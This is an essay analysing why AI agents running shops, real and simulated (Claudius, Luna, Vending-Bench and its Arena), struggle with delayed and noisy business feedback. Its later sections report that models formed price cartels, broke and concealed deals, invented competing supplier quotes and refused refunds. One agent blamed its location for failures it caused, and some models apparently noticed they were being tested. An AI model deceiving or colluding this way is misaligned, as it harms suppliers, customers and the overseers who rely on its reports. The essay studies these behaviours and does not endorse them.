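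Weak memory would explain why the discounts returned, and perhaps why Luna lost track of its own attendance policy in San Francisco. It can't explain why Claudius quoted a price for a cube without looking it up. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested a related cause for the trouble in the newsroom. Claudius may have found it harder to keep track of its goals as conversations and instructions filled the context window. If so, sending the agent more feedback without removing older material could make the problem worse.

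### Do people check prices because they once lost money?

The best reply for the feedback view is that people also had to learn to make these checks. A shopkeeper looks up the cost before quoting a price because they, or someone who trained them, once lost money by guessing. Anthropic similarly compares checklists, like the procedures it imposed on Claudius, to institutional memory that helps employees avoid common mistakes. Claudius could have avoided losing money on a cube just by checking the price, but the habit of checking may come from years of bad outcomes.

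This is probably right about people, but it changes the explanation. The missing feedback becomes the experience a person would have brought to the job, rather than a late sales report during Claudius's month in the shop. The reply therefore supports the missing-training explanation and undercuts much of the missing-signal one. People can also teach a habit to others who never suffered the loss that produced it. A new shop assistant can learn on the first day to check the invoice before quoting a price, and Anthropic's prompts gave Claudius similar instructions.

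Claudius also had its own losses to learn from, but according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*, it sometimes recognized its poor pricing but never kept to a change for long. This fits the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements as they practice, while a model's user has no comparable way to teach it. He compares teaching a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written instructions to the next, who has never played. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he adds that workers are valuable because nobody has to build a special training program for every small part of their job.

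If Patel is right, the employee's objection could improve Claudius's answers during that conversation but not its behavior afterward. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He thinks better context, examples and tools could fix much of the problem without any change to how models learn. For example, when a coding agent undoes an improvement because it has forgotten the reason for it, he suggests writing the reason into the code, where the agent will see it the next time it considers a change. A shop could similarly record each item's cost and the reason for its price next to the price. Showing Claudius its purchase costs in the second phase was a step in this direction.

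The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz quotes, partly agrees with each of them. He guesses that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting after very few examples. He thinks AI models are worse at judging their own results and learn less from each one, but that these are differences of degree that developers are already reducing. He also thinks that something other than poor learning on the job limits AI in most useful tasks. In programming, for example, he thought the models of the time typically failed because they were poor agents or simply confused. Programming usually offers quick tests, so fast feedback had not been enough there either.

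Greenblatt's point about learning from few examples matters most for the mistakes that Claudius could not have avoided by doing a calculation. If an agent needs more examples than a person does to learn the right price for a popular item, a month of sales from one small refrigerator may not be enough.

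## Why are business results hard to learn from?

An agent that checks its costs can avoid selling at a loss, but it still has to find the price that earns the most. Suppose a shop sells an average of 20 cans of a drink a day at $2.50, and each can costs it $1.50. At $2.75 it would sell an average of 17. Average daily profit would rise from $20.00 (20 × $1.00) to $21.25 (17 × $1.25), a gain of $1.25 a day, or about $456 a year. But the agent doesn't know these averages, because it sees only daily sales figures, which vary.

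### Detecting a better price

The Poisson distribution is a common model of such sales. Under this model, customers arrive independently at a steady average rate, and the variance of daily sales (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean. At $2.50 the variance is 20, so sales typically differ from the average by four or five cans. The profit on each can is $1.00, so the variance of daily profit is also 20, in squared dollars. At $2.75, average sales are 17 cans and the profit on each is $1.25, so the variance of daily profit is 17 × 1.25², or about 26.6.

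The number of days the shop needs at each price is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s₁² + s₂²) / d²,

where s₁² and s₂² are the variances of daily profit at the two prices and d is the difference in average profit. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% if the prices are equally profitable. The 0.84 gives the shop an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really is as large as d. Here n is 7.84 × 46.56 / 1.5625, or about 234 days at each price. The full test would take more than 15 months, and Claudius ran the office shop for about one.

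The agent would learn much sooner that it was selling fewer cans. With cans instead of dollars in the formula, a drop from 20 to 17 a day takes only about 33 days at each price to detect. Profit takes longer because the higher price breaks even at 16 cans a day, so the agent has to tell average sales of 17 from average sales of 16. It might well see the drop in sales and reverse the price increase before it could tell that the increase had raised profit.

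A shopkeeper doesn't need this much proof to act. After 30 days at each price, the better price has about an 84% chance of being ahead, so it is reasonable to keep whichever has earned more. Over a year, this rule would cost the shop about $98 on average, because the shop spends a month at the worse price and might then keep it. Never trying $2.75 would cost $456. If the increase had instead made the shop worse off by the same amount, the trial would still have cost about $98, and leaving the price alone would have cost nothing. Weak evidence is often enough for a small decision that the shop can reverse, but the agent has to run the trial to get that evidence.

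The Poisson model probably underestimates how long the test would take, because hot days, meetings and holidays make real sales vary more than it assumes. If the variance were twice as large, the test would take twice as long. A shop could shorten the test by trying the same price increase on several products. With ten similar drinks that responded in the same way, it would take about 24 days at each price, although customers might switch between drinks and distort the comparison.

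Faster reports would not shorten the test. The screen in the Stockholm café showed revenue in real time, but a day's sales are just as noisy whether the agent reads them immediately or a month later.

When the shop sells below cost, however, noise in sales affects only the size of the loss, because profit is the margin on each item multiplied by the number sold. At $1.25, the drink loses $0.25 a can, so the shop loses $5 if it sells 20 and $10 if it sells 40.

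### Advertising to millions of people

Large companies have far more sales to learn from, but they often look for much smaller effects. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analyzes 25 field experiments with major American retailers and brokerages, which together spent $2.8 million on online ads. Most of the experiments reached millions of customers, but the median confidence interval for the return on ad spending was still more than 100 percentage points wide. With an interval that wide, a campaign with an estimated return of 25% could have lost 25% of its cost or made a 75% profit.

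The experiments were unusually well designed. They compared people who were eligible to see a company's ads with a randomly chosen control group. The retailers also supplied records of what individual customers bought online and in stores, so the companies could measure sales directly instead of relying on clicks.

*On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013), an earlier version of the study, works through a typical retail campaign. The campaign costs $0.14 per person, and the retailer keeps half of each sale as gross profit. To earn a 25% return, the ads must raise sales by $0.35 per person, which brings in $0.175 of gross profit. People spend $7 on average during the campaign, but most buy nothing and a few buy a lot, so the standard deviation is $75. That much variation makes a 35-cent increase hard to detect.

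With two million people, half of them in the control group, the experiment would usually show that such a campaign had some effect. With 200,000, it would miss the effect 74% of the time. Knowing that ads have some effect is less useful than knowing whether they pay for themselves. Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. None could reliably distinguish a 10% return from breaking even, and the most precise would have needed about seven times as many people to do so.

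A company that simply compares customers who saw its ads with customers who didn't may misjudge how well the ads worked. Suppose an ad costs half a cent to show and each extra buyer is worth $30 in profit. The ad breaks even if it persuades one in 6,000 people who see it to buy. If the company shows it to people who were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy, that difference is 600 times as large as the break-even effect, and collecting more data of the same kind won't remove it.

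Lewis and Rao warn that their results may not apply to small firms or new products. Ads also affect customers much less than prices do. The study is still useful for judging the shops, because even advertisers with real money at stake and data that few businesses can match couldn't tell which campaigns were profitable. Similar companies in the same industry also spend very different amounts on advertising, which Lewis and Rao attribute to the lack of information. If results were easy to learn from, we might expect competition to have made these companies' spending more similar.

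### Which decision caused the result?

In the price test, the agent knows which decision it is evaluating and which days to compare, but when results arrive late, it may know neither. In the simulated wholesale business in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026), for example, customers who receive too little produce reduce their orders some weeks later. Credit assignment is the task of working out which earlier decision caused a later result. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes trace this problem in AI back to Marvin Minsky's work in 1961.

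Reinforcement learning usually deals with delay by adding up everything that happens after a decision. If r is the profit on a given day, the return from a decision on day t over the next k days is

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + rₜ₊₂ + … + rₜ₊ₖ.

An agent can add up the results from the k days after a decision. This sum is called the return, and many versions give later days less weight. The agent can then compare the average return after one choice with the average return after another. It doesn't have to know the delay in advance, because the return includes the decision's effect on whichever of the k days it appears. But the return also includes the effects of everything else that happened in those days.

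Suppose a reminder email to customers raises the shop's profit by $5 thirty days after the agent sends it and has no effect on any other day. Daily profit has a variance of 20, as in the price example. An agent that knew about the delay could compare days that fall thirty days after an email with days that don't. By the same formula, it would need about 13 of each.

An agent that knew only that the effect would appear within 30 days would have to compare 30-day totals. The variances of independent days add up, so each total has a variance of 600, instead of 20 for a single day. The agent would need about 377 totals with an email and 377 without, which would take about 62 years if the periods didn't overlap. The email is just as effective in both cases and the money arrives on the same day, but this agent also has to average out 29 days of irrelevant sales.

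The agent's other decisions add more noise. Suppose it makes an unrelated choice every day, such as which drink to put at the front, and each choice is equally likely to raise or lower that day's profit by $5. This adds 25 to the variance of each day's profit, which raises the variance of the 30-day total to 1,350. The agent now needs about 848 totals of each kind.

These numbers hold only if the daily choices are unrelated to the emails. If the agent always cuts prices in the weeks it sends a reminder, it can't separate the two effects, however much data it collects. It would sometimes have to do one without the other.

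An agent can do better if it already understands part of the business. It can subtract the effects of weather or promotions that it can predict, and some training methods are designed to reduce the same variance by redistributing a late reward among the earlier steps. It can also reason about causes. When the Stockholm café had no bread because Mona had missed the bakery's deadline, the cause could be identified without 377 mornings of data. The calculation assumes an agent that knows nothing about how its decisions lead to results, but a language model usually has some of that knowledge. It helps less when several explanations are plausible, as when a regular customer stops coming.

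### Sales that leave no record

A shop that runs out of stock can't see the sales it missed, however long it waits, as in the earlier sandwich example. Researchers usually study this problem with a "newsvendor", a seller who must order before knowing demand and can't keep what is left over, like someone selling daily newspapers.

Han and colleagues found that the seller can still use how often it runs out to guide its orders. Suppose each leftover newspaper costs $1 and each missed sale costs $3. The seller does best to stock enough to meet all demand on three days out of four, because the ideal share of days is the cost of a missed sale divided by the sum of the two costs. It can approach this level by ordering three more newspapers after selling out and one fewer after having some left. These changes balance when the seller runs out on a quarter of days. Making the adjustments smaller over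 time lets the order settle.

Huh and Rusmevichientong (2009), in *A Nonparametric Asymptotic Analysis of Inventory Planning with Censored Demand*, develop policies that learn in this gradual way from past sales alone. The policies' average cost approaches that of a manager who knew the pattern of demand from the start. Zhang, Ye and Haskell (2020), in *Asymptotic analysis for data-driven inventory policies*, describe a guaranteed limit on the extra cost that shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of days, so halving it takes about four times as many days.

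The rule treats selling out as a sign of unmet demand. That works well for a seller of thousands of newspapers, whose stock will almost never exactly match demand. But a small shop that sells its last can may have turned away five people or nobody. Besbes and Muharremoglu (2013), in *On Implications of Demand Censoring in the Newsvendor Problem*, show how much this matters by calculating how much more a seller must pay, in the worst case, than a seller who knows the pattern of demand.

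If a seller of small whole quantities can see all demand, its total extra cost stays below a fixed limit no matter how long it trades. If it sees only sales, the total grows with the logarithm of the number of days. That growth is slow (going from 100 days to 10,000 only doubles the logarithm), but the seller has to keep ordering more than its best estimate from time to time to find out whether it is missing customers. The total also stays below a fixed limit if the seller records each day whether it lost any sales, even if it doesn't count them.

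A shop can cheaply learn what customers wanted but couldn't buy. Besbes and Muharremoglu suggest putting up signs that invite customers to ask about missing items, having staff note when someone accepts a substitute, and recording clicks on products that have sold out online. Similarly, office workers could message Claudius on Slack when the refrigerator was out of their favorite drink.

*The Censored Newsvendor and the Optimal Acquisition of Information* shows that a seller that can't see how many sales it loses when stock runs out should order more than would be best for the current period alone, because extra stock lets it learn more about demand. An agent strictly instructed to avoid waste might never place such an order.

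Correcting old sales figures for stockouts can still lead to the wrong stock levels. *Confidence Intervals for Data-Driven Inventory Policies with Demand Censoring* (Ban, 2015) shows this for a standard type of reordering policy. Estimating what sales would have been without the stockouts, then choosing stock levels from the corrected data, gives inconsistent estimates, meaning that they don't settle on the right levels even with unlimited data.

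Stock limits distort price tests too. Suppose the shop in the first example puts out 20 cans each morning. At $2.50, demand averages 20 cans a day, but the shop loses sales when demand is higher, so it sells only about 18.2. At $2.75, it runs out less often and sells about 16.4. Profit is about $18.22 a day at the lower price and $20.51 at the higher one. The higher price appears to add $2.29 a day, nearly twice the $1.25 it would add if the shop never ran out. The agent's accounts would be correct, but if it later stocked more cans, it would overestimate the benefit of the higher price.

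### How people handle delayed results

People have trouble with delays even when the business is simple and they have most of the facts. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987, published in a journal in 1989) reports on the beer distribution game, which management teachers at MIT developed. Four players run a supply chain made up of a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill orders from the player below them and order more beer from the player above, and it arrives several weeks later. Holding a case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and owing one to a customer costs $1.00. Each team put money into a pot, and the team with the lowest costs won it all.

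Players couldn't discuss their orders, and only the retailer saw customer demand. Demand was four cases a week until week 5, when it rose to eight and stayed there. Players didn't know this in advance, but the pattern was simple, and weather and rival shops didn't affect it.

The average team's costs were ten times those of the benchmark, a fixed ordering rule with well-chosen settings that used no more information than the players had. As stocks ran down, players ordered more and more. The beer arrived weeks later, when they no longer needed it, and stocks piled up. Customers had raised their orders by only four cases, but factory orders reached an average peak of 32 a week.

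Sterman tested whether the players seemed to follow a rule of this form:

order = expected demand + a × (target − stock − b × goods on order).

Here a is how quickly a player tries to correct a shortage, and b is the share of goods already on order that the player takes into account. If b is 1, the player counts everything on its way, and if b is 0, the player forgets each order until it arrives. Sterman compares a player who forgets orders to a hungry diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes, until the first one comes.

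The rule explained about 71% of the variation in the average player's orders. The average estimate of b, the share of goods on order that a player took into account, was 0.34. At that value, a player who was 10 cases short and had already ordered 10 extra would order six or seven more if they tried to correct the whole shortage at once. Only five of the 44 players took more than two thirds of the goods on order into account. Most players also blamed outside events for swings that their own orders had caused.

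The players kept a written record of their own orders and could have used it to work out roughly what was still to come, so missing information didn't cause their mistake. In this respect they resemble the agents that had useful figures and didn't act on them. But the game doesn't isolate the effect of delay, since each player also had to cope with the other three. The results also come from only 11 of the 48 games, because Sterman discarded those with too many bookkeeping errors.

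In *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*, Diehl and Sterman (1995) used a one-person task and varied the delays and the side effects of the player's own decisions. People did worse as both increased. This is closer to the comparison we want for AI agents, because the basic task stays the same while the feedback changes.

People in the beer game played only once, but practice doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets*, people repeated a simulated business task. Their average performance improved, but complex feedback hurt it as much after practice as before. They got better at using some of the available cues without coming to understand how the system worked. A shopkeeper could likewise get better at routine ordering and still be surprised when a customer leaves because of a decision made two months earlier.

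### When experience produces good judgment

Experience does make people reliable in some jobs. In a 2009 article, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein described two conditions for this. The environment has to contain regular patterns that a person can use to predict what will happen, and the person needs enough practice with good feedback to learn them. Firefighters and nurses can often meet both conditions. Stock pickers usually can't, however experienced or confident they are, because share prices have too few stable patterns.

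The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguishes between kind and wicked learning environments. Feedback in a kind environment is prompt and accurate, so people tend to learn the right lessons, while feedback in a wicked one is missing, late or misleading. His best-known example of a wicked environment is a doctor who felt patients' tongues and predicted that they would develop typhoid. The predictions kept coming true because the doctor's unwashed hands were spreading the disease, and each case made him more confident.

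An agent whose small orders keep its recorded sales low is in a similar trap, and the customers who welcomed Claudius's discounts also gave it misleading feedback. But a shop is wicked only in some respects. A supplier's invoice shows costs promptly and accurately, while the best price or the effect of an ad may remain uncertain for months, so a shopkeeper can become very good at one part of the job while learning little about another.

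### Learning without changing the weights

These studies describe people, whose habits change as they practice. A model running a shop normally keeps the same weights and learns only through its context and notes, so the conditions Kahneman and Klein describe apply most directly to its training, when feedback does change the weights. A model trained mainly on programming tasks with quick tests may have learned in a kind environment and then been deployed in a wicked one.

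Business students and executives also made poor decisions about delayed results in the beer game, so the agents' poor decisions about them aren't evidence of a defect peculiar to language models. But nothing in the beer game suggests that an experienced shopkeeper would make the agents' simpler mistakes, such as turning down $100 for a $15 six-pack.

A model could also avoid some of the errors that people make. It doesn't need years of practice to learn to subtract the goods on order from a shortage, since it may already know the rule from its training data and can apply it every time with a program. The harness could show outstanding orders beside the current stock, but Sterman's players had this information and mostly neglected it. A fixed procedure that does the subtraction might therefore work better than displaying the orders.

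Even the long price test requires no change to the agent's weights. Under the Poisson model, the agent needs only four numbers in its notes: how many days it has tried each price and how many cans it has sold at each. It could pass these from one session to the next for all 468 days. Keeping to the price schedule for that long while customers asked for discounts would be harder.

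## What do profits in a simulated shop say about a real one?

A simulator can run months of trading in a few hours. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine, then charges it $2 a day. The agent has to find suppliers, order goods, set prices and collect the takings. Each run lasted up to 2,000 messages, which usually took five to ten hours of real time, and ended early if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row. An agent that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days. Andon Labs has since replaced this version with *Vending-Bench 2*, which keeps the starting money and the fee but runs for a full simulated year.

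### How the simulated shop works

In the original version, the agent buys stock by searching the web for wholesalers and emailing them. If the address belongs to a real company, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, writes a reply the next day using facts about the company from a web search. The goods arrive a few days after the order. A second agent, directed by the first, does physical jobs such as filling the machine and collecting cash.

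GPT-4o also makes up the demand figures for each product: its usual daily sales, a reference price and a price elasticity, which is how strongly sales respond to a change in price. Suppose a drink usually sells 20 cans a day at $2.50, and each 1% increase in price cuts sales by 1.5%. At $2.75, which is 10% higher, the machine would sell about 17. The simulator then adjusts this number for the weekday, month and weather, cuts it by up to half if the machine offers too many products, and adds random noise. Sales can't exceed the stock in the machine, so demand is censored here too.

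None of these steps depends on past prices or on how the agent has treated its customers. So a new price has its full effect the same day, and no regular customer stops coming because of something that happened a month ago. Sales in the original Vending-Bench respond surprisingly quickly for a test of long-term management. Most of the delay comes from waiting for deliveries and from money tied up in stock.

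Every morning the agent learns what it sold and whether it has new email, and it can check its bank balance and storage at any time. In Vending-Bench 2, the agent is told that only its bank balance after one year will count. The published score is the average of that balance over five runs. Nobody can calculate it until the runs are over, but the agent's current balance gives it nearly the same information throughout the year. The score does little to explain why an agent succeeded or failed, a limit that *AutoVend* notes for final results in general.

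Some agents learned from the daily figures. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked each product's average sales and noticed that weekends were busier. Backlund and Petersson had built the weekend pattern into the simulator, and the one person who tried the task missed it.

Other runs collapsed after the agent mishandled signals that were prompt and easy to check. A supplier would confirm an order and give an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent would try to stock the machine before the goods had arrived and get an error. It only had to wait for the delivery notice, but in one run Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. In another, the same model blamed poor sales on the machine's location, although it had failed to stock the machine properly.

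A full context window doesn't explain these failures well either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped making sales an average of 51 days after its window had filled. When Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, more of its own history, it did worse.

### Scores for people and models

The person who tried the original simulation knew nothing about it beforehand, worked for five hours and finished with a net worth of $844.05. In this version, net worth included cash and unsold stock at its purchase price. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,217.93 over five runs and OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $906.86, while the other seven models did worse than the person. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unreliable, though, and in its worst run it sold nothing and ended with $476.

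The person also traded for less time, reaching only day 67. Judging from the paper's averages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's runs lasted roughly 124 days and o3-mini's about 107. Claude therefore gained about $14 a day, the person $5 and o3-mini $4, so o3-mini finished ahead of the person only because it traded for longer.

Scores in Vending-Bench 2 are much higher, but we can't compare them directly with the earlier ones because the length, suppliers and scoring all changed. The table gives some leading results from late September 2026, taken from the public leaderboard and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which reports six runs for each new model.

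| Model, playing alone | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |

Small gaps in the table mean little. Opus 5 leads Opus 4.7 by $245, but Andon Labs gives a margin of more than $2,000 either way for Opus 5 alone. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year. GPT-6 Astra reached about a quarter of that. But the only measured human result is still one beginner's attempt at the older version.

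The scores also leave out the cost of running the model. A simulated year costs $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting these fees shrinks Astra's lead from $1,087 to $381.

Rent matters far more, since the simulated business pays $2 a day for its location and Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco, pays $250. GPT-6 Astra's simulated profit of about $41 a day would cover about a sixth of the boutique's rent. Andon Labs reports that Claude Fable 5.1 turned its $500 into $5,422 in the simulation. The boutique was running on the closely related Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, and News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes the shop as not yet profitable in mid-September. With such different rents, equally capable managers could have produced both results.

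### Would the office shopkeeper have made money here?

The Vending-Bench paper has no result for Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model behind Claudius. The closest model it covers is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which increased its net worth in three of five runs.

If Sonnet 3.7 would also have made a profit in the simulation, slow feedback would be a poor explanation for its loss in the office, because it could track its stock and cash in both places. Weather and random noise also made sales vary in the simulation, as they do in a real shop. More likely, the simulation left out the situations in which Claudius lost money. A formula determined what simulated buyers bought, so they couldn't ask for a discount code, order a tungsten cube or spend ten messages arguing that they deserved a free bag of chips. They also couldn't offer $100 for a $15 six-pack, so the simulation never tested whether the agent would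 accept.

If Sonnet 3.7 would have lost money in the simulation too, that would suggest its losses in the real shop had less to do with its customers and more to do with general weakness at running a business. There is some evidence that agents can price badly without anyone pressing them. GPT-4o mini sold an average of 473 items to the person's 344, but it charged too little and finished with only $582.

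### Competing with other agents

Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents' machines at the same location. The agents can email each other, trade goods and send money, and each has its own score. In mid-2026 Opus 5 played against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each model had information that its rivals were AI models, but the rivals appeared only under human pseudonyms.

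Opus 5 earned the $11,182 while playing alone, but Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) both present it as the model's average in the competition. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that GPT-5.6 Sol came first in the July competition with about $7,400, while Opus 5 had about $7,000 and Kimi K3 about $3,200.

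Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50, then immediately charged $2.14 itself. The business site Inc. Russia reports that Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight and that it matched the lower price the next day. Sol then demanded that the location's management punish Opus 5, but management sent the same automated reply to all the agents' complaints about each other and never acted. Opus 5 didn't need months of data to spot the problem because the drop in sales was so large and showed up the next morning.

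Opus 5 then suggested that the agents divide the products among themselves. It turned down one price agreement because the agreement might violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but Andon Labs found that it proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. It also offered rivals a truce while planning to keep undercutting them on its most profitable items. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements across its games, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi. It abandoned one deal with Kimi and didn't mention this for a week.

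It treated suppliers and customers equally harshly. It made up lower quotes from competing suppliers to push prices down. Across six games, it paid customers only $8.54 in refunds, while Sol paid $655 and still won. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money and tokens (the units of text a model processes), with no clear penalty.

That was probably a correct reading of the game. If an angry customer never buys less or warns others, refusing a refund leaves more money in the account. A real shopkeeper whose customers share an office and a Slack channel would soon hear complaints and might lose their business. The simulation lacks this delayed consequence, so profits from refusing refunds may not carry over to a real shop. The amounts are small, however. If Sol's $655 covers the same six games, it spent about $109 a game, so refunds can't account for much of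 anyone's profit.

Later models behaved differently. In four Arena games in September, Claude Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about 30 times, though it still lied to suppliers and refused refunds. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games and was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers.

### Why was the office agent so much softer?

The two shops differ in much more than how soon results arrive. Claudius gave goods away to people who asked nicely, while Opus 5 ignored customers it owed money to.

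| | Office shop, first month | Vending-Bench 2 and the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Newer models, such as Claude Opus 5 |
| **Instructions** | Make a profit and avoid bankruptcy | Maximize the final bank balance, the only thing that counts |
| **Customers** | Employees who could bargain over Slack | Simulated buyers who may demand refunds |
| **After running out of money** | People could decide to continue | The simulation ends |
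| **People affected** | Real | Simulated |

We can partly rule out newer models as the explanation, because Claude Fable 5 worked in both settings. In July, it was running Andon Market under the name Luna when an employee said they would be half an hour late, went silent and opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna replied "no stress, get here safe" and logged the delay as no issue. A month earlier, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that the same model had lied to a supplier in the simulation about a cheaper competing quote. Fable 5 was also the only one of three models to start colluding on prices in the simulation's Arena games.

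So a model that bargains ruthlessly in a simulation may still be lenient in a real shop. The comparison isn't exact, because an employee who is running late is very different from a wholesaler, and Vending-Bench has no employees. Fable 5 might also have lied to Andon Market's suppliers, or forgiven a simulated worker. But its leniency is hard to attribute to slow feedback, because the message about running late arrived before the shop was due to open, and Luna itself had logged the delay.

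Different instructions may explain part of the contrast. Anthropic told Claudius to generate profits, which an agent could take to include keeping customers happy. Manthorpe (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that Andon Labs told the simulated shopkeeper to do "whatever it takes" to maximize its bank balance, wording that sounds like permission to ignore other people's interests. Instructions can also restrain agents. TechRepublic cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, a test of how AI models manage other AI models, in which a clear instruction not to coerce anyone reduced the most extreme behavior in all the models.

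Real customers also differ from simulated ones. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven of its machines in the offices of AI and related companies, where customers can request new items and custom orders over Slack. An assistant trained to be helpful therefore gets a steady stream of requests. In the original simulation nobody asks for anything, and in Vending-Bench 2 the customers who write mostly want refunds, so an agent has fewer chances to be generous.

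The models may also have known that nobody real was involved. Manthorpe reports that Opus 4.6 worked out that it was in a simulation. According to Inc. Russia, Andon Labs' researchers accept that the models in the July games knew this too, and they treat the behavior as individual observations rather than firm grounds for ranking models by trustworthiness. Vending Times, however, reports that it is unclear whether the models recognized the experiment. Petersson argues that people can tell a video game from real life but that nobody has established the same about AI models.

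If a model recognizes that the shop is simulated, lying to a supplier may be like bluffing in poker, and we could infer little from it about how the model would treat a real wholesaler. If the model doesn't recognize this, its conduct is more worrying but also better evidence. A direct test would be to run the same model in the same simulated shop and vary only whether it believes the suppliers and customers are real.

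The previous shops faced no threat of closure. Backlund and Petersson varied that threat by charging GPT-4o mini a daily fee of $0, $2 or $5. At $5, every run ended before day 100. With no fee, the agent sold no more than at $2 and seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day. They suggest that it lacked the pressure of a recurring cost. This slightly supports the missing-stakes explanation, but raising the fee didn't make the agent run the shop better, and the experiment used only one weak model with five runs at each fee.

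### Suppliers who believe what they read

A simulated supplier may also reward claims that a real one would check. Claude World, a site about Anthropic's models, reports that Opus 4.6 got a 40% lower price by telling a supplier that it was a loyal customer and ordered more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone. It had also bought from competitors, and it placed only one more order with this supplier.

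On a drink that costs $1.50 and sells for $2.50, a discount of that size would lower the cost to $0.90 and raise the profit from $1.00 to $1.60. A real wholesaler could easily check the customer's past orders, or offer the lower price only after the customer had bought the promised quantity. If the model that plays the supplier does neither, the final balance partly measures skill at persuading another language model.

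Andon Labs drew on its experience with real machines to make suppliers tougher in the second version. Some now quote unreasonable prices or advertise one thing and deliver another. Even honest ones bargain, deliveries can run late, and a trusted supplier can go out of business. These changes hurt careless agents. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes Andon Labs on GPT-5.1, which paid a supplier before settling what it was buying, but the supplier had closed. The model also paid $2.40 for cans of soda and $6 for energy drinks.

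This reply answers only part of the objection, because the worry is that the agent can cheat the supplier too easily, and the reply shows only that a supplier can cheat the agent. Opus 4.6 got its 40% discount in the second version, and Opus 5.5 also got a discount there. After failing to talk its supplier down from $1.35 to $1.00 per soda, Opus 5.5 told a competing supplier that it already paid $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price. Andon Labs counts such a statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or its reasoning shows that it made the number up, so these aren't lapses of memory.

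Real suppliers also fall for bluffs, and some agents do well without them. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models but earned less, possibly because it was more honest. However, GPT-6 Astra has the highest score of all, and Andon Labs never caught it lying, so its success must have come from other things. Andon Labs says that the best models work steadily through the whole year and find good prices, either by negotiating persistently or by looking for better suppliers.

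We can't learn from the office shop how often a false promise would work on a real wholesaler, because Andon Labs' own staff answered Claudius's emails. The Stockholm café and the San Francisco boutique buy from outside companies, so their invoices would be a better test of whether agents can bargain as well with real suppliers as they do with simulated ones.

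## Do agents respond in time to consequences that arrive late?

In Vending-Bench, an agent could refuse a refund without losing the customer a month later. Other simulators include such delayed effects. In Chen and colleagues' simulated startup, a cut in quality drives customers away over the following month. In Bansal and colleagues' simulated wholesale business, a restaurant orders less in later weeks if it receives too little produce. The agent can check its records at any time, but it has to connect what it sees with its earlier actions and change course before it has lost most of the business.

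### A startup that has to lose money first

The startup begins with $1 million and no customers. The agent makes decisions a week at a time, using 34 tools for prices, advertising, product development, support and other matters. The run ends if cash falls below zero. Customers pay every 30 days. On the billing day, each customer compares the product's quality with what they expect at that price, and cancels if no plan is good enough.

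Suppose the agent cuts spending on quality on March 1. The bank balance improves at once. If billing days fall evenly over the month, half of the customers who will leave because of the cut are still there on March 15. Their satisfaction, which the agent can't see, also changes gradually:

satisfaction today = λ × satisfaction yesterday + (1 − λ) × quality surplus today.

The quality surplus is the difference between the quality a customer gets and the quality they expect for the price, and λ sets how slowly opinions change. With λ at 0.9, for example, satisfaction moves only about halfway to its new level in the first week. Low satisfaction then hurts the company's reputation, so fewer new customers arrive.

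Chen and colleagues ran each of 16 models three times, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. Only three models finished any run with more than the $1 million they started with. In their best runs, Claude Fable 5 ended with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. Each also went bankrupt at least once, and both of Sol's other runs failed around day 190. GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million at one point, but its only run to avoid bankruptcy ended with $33,260.

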